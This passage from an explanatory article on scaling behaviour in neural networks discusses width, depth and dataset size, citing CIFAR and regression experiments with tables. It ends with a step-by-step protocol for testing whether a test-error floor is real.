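Something similar may happen in real sweeps. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, widened two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-100 with five seeds per width. They measured accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between a network's stated confidence and its accuracy. The last widening of one architecture raised accuracy by only 0.14 points but increased calibration error from 0.059 to 0.072. In the other, a plain convolutional network, calibration error rose from 0.013 at the narrowest width to 0.110 and then fell to 0.082. The narrowest network is the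 best by this measure because its average confidence, 42.5%, is close to its accuracy, although it gets 58% of the test images wrong.

### Architecture and depth

The architecture that levelled off was MobileNetV2, which engineers designed to need little computation. Alnemari and colleagues multiplied its standard channel counts by factors from 0.1 to 3, with the same training recipe throughout. Since the steps between widths are unequal, the last column converts the gains to a full doubling of width:

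| Width multiplier | Parameters | Test accuracy | Gain from last step | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.4 million | 67.00% | – | – |
| 1.5 | 5.1 million | 69.34% | 2.34 points | 4.0 points |
| 2.0 | 9.0 million | 70.01% | 0.67 points | 1.6 points |
| 3.0 | 19.8 million | 70.15% | 0.14 points | 0.2 points |

The last gain is about one standard error, so it could be zero. The power law fitted to the whole sweep predicts a gain of 2.4 points there, so the flattening is much larger than the noise.

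Alnemari and colleagues suggest that MobileNetV2 hits a ceiling earlier than the plain network, but note that they tested the plain network only up to 4.7 million parameters. It reached 75.3% accuracy at that size, and its last step, from 48 to 64 base channels, still gained 1.5 points. At similar sizes, the two architectures were improving at about the same relative rate. MobileNetV2's error fell roughly as N^(−0.094) between 2.4 and 5.1 million parameters, where N is the number of parameters, and the plain network's error fell as N^(−0.10) between 2.7 and 4.7 million. The plain network may also level off at 20 million parameters.

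Training length adds some doubt. Doubling it from 200 to 400 epochs changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points in the three plain networks tested. That is reassuring for the plain network, but a change of that size would be larger than MobileNetV2's last gain.

MobileNetV2's accuracy also rises unevenly with width. Going from multiplier 0.10 to 0.15 added 4.1 points, the next step to 0.25 added only 1.2, and the step to 0.35 added 3.4. The pattern was the same across all five seeds, so seed variation can't account for it. Alnemari and colleagues suspect that some layers change size in jumps, because a layer must have a whole number of channels. If so, the unevenness comes from rounding and is not a general effect of width.

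Depth can change the shape of the curve too. In the five-input regression, Kim and colleagues trained networks with one, two and four hidden layers, again on 500 examples. These are mean squared test errors over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8:

| Width | One hidden layer | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.75 | 3.43 | 4.21 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 3.21 | 3.05 |
| 500 | 3.56 | 3.22 | 3.10 |
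| 900 | 3.47 | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | 3.17 | 3.83 |

With one hidden layer, the error peaks between widths 100 and 200 and is still falling at 1,000. With two, it is flat from width 100. Much of this difference comes from plotting error against width rather than parameter count. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units has 10,801 parameters, more than the 7,001 of a network with a single layer of 1,000, so it is already far past its threshold. With four layers, the error appears to rise at width 1,000, but Kim and colleagues cut the learning rate there from 0.002 to 0.0001 to stop the gradients from exploding, so that result is weak evidence of a floor.

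Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks*, varied both depth and width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five seeds. In residual networks, each block adds its output to its input. Test loss fell substantially from narrow to moderate widths, especially in deeper networks, and then flattened. On CIFAR-10, it also rose again when the networks became very deep, and adding depth helped less reliably in narrow networks than in wide ones. A width sweep at one depth can therefore miss the best combination of depth and width.

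Their theory could explain the saturation. Adding a block can create a direction of change that lowers the training loss. In a wider network, that direction is more likely to lower the test loss too, and under their assumptions the chance that it doesn't shrinks as one over the width. Once that chance is small, more width helps little. The theorem is about adding layers, so the flat width curves are consistent with it but do not test it directly.

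### Fixed data and growing data

The amount of training data can determine whether extra width raises test error. Kim and colleagues generated labels from a small network with two hidden layers of 5 units, then trained networks of several widths on them. With 500 examples, the mean test error was 0.05 at width 5, 0.08 at width 10 and 0.21 at width 1,000. With 50,000 examples, it was 0.01 at all three widths, which is the noise level. The widest network had about a million parameters, so it was heavily overparameterised in both cases.

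Developers usually increase the training text when they make a language model larger. Cheng and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. A model with a billion parameters would get 20 billion tokens, and training usually ends before the model has fitted them. The widest MobileNetV2, by contrast, had 396 parameters per training image. A token is not equivalent to an image, but the difference between the two ratios is large.

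In an invented example, the error above the noise level is the sum of two parts that each start at 10 points. One part falls as N^(−1/3), where N is the number of parameters, and the other falls as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of examples.

| Model size | Error, data fixed | Error, data growing with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 4× | 16.3 | 12.6 |
| 16× | 14.0 | 7.9 |
| 64× | 12.5 | 5.0 |

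With fixed data, the curve flattens towards 10 points. When data grow with the model, the error keeps falling at the same relative rate. The ratio of parameters to examples also stays constant, so the models never cross an interpolation threshold. Language models can therefore improve smoothly even if a sweep on a fixed dataset shows a plateau, or even a floor.

### A protocol for finding a real floor

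1. Choose widths from below the interpolation threshold to well beyond it, with closer spacing near the threshold and near any low point. Use channel counts that scale every layer exactly, and record the training error at each width.

2. Subtract the untrained network's output from the predictions, and report the parameterisation.

3. At every width, search the same grid of learning rates and weight decays, with neighbouring values no more than about threefold apart. Choose between them on held-out images, and extend the grid if the best value is at its edge. Ten widths, six learning rates and five weight decays take 300 runs.

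4. Train every network to the same training loss. Then double the training time at the lowest point and at the widest network. If either error moves by as much as the depth of the floor, the runs were too short.

5. Record accuracy, test loss and ensemble error.

6. Confirm the floor with new seeds, new training samples and fresh test images, at the candidate width and on both sides of it.

7. Repeat the sweep with four times as much data, and separately with α shrinking as 1/√h. A floor that moves to larger widths with more data suggests that the data were too few to learn every feature. A floor that disappears when α shrinks suggests that the wider networks had stopped learning features.
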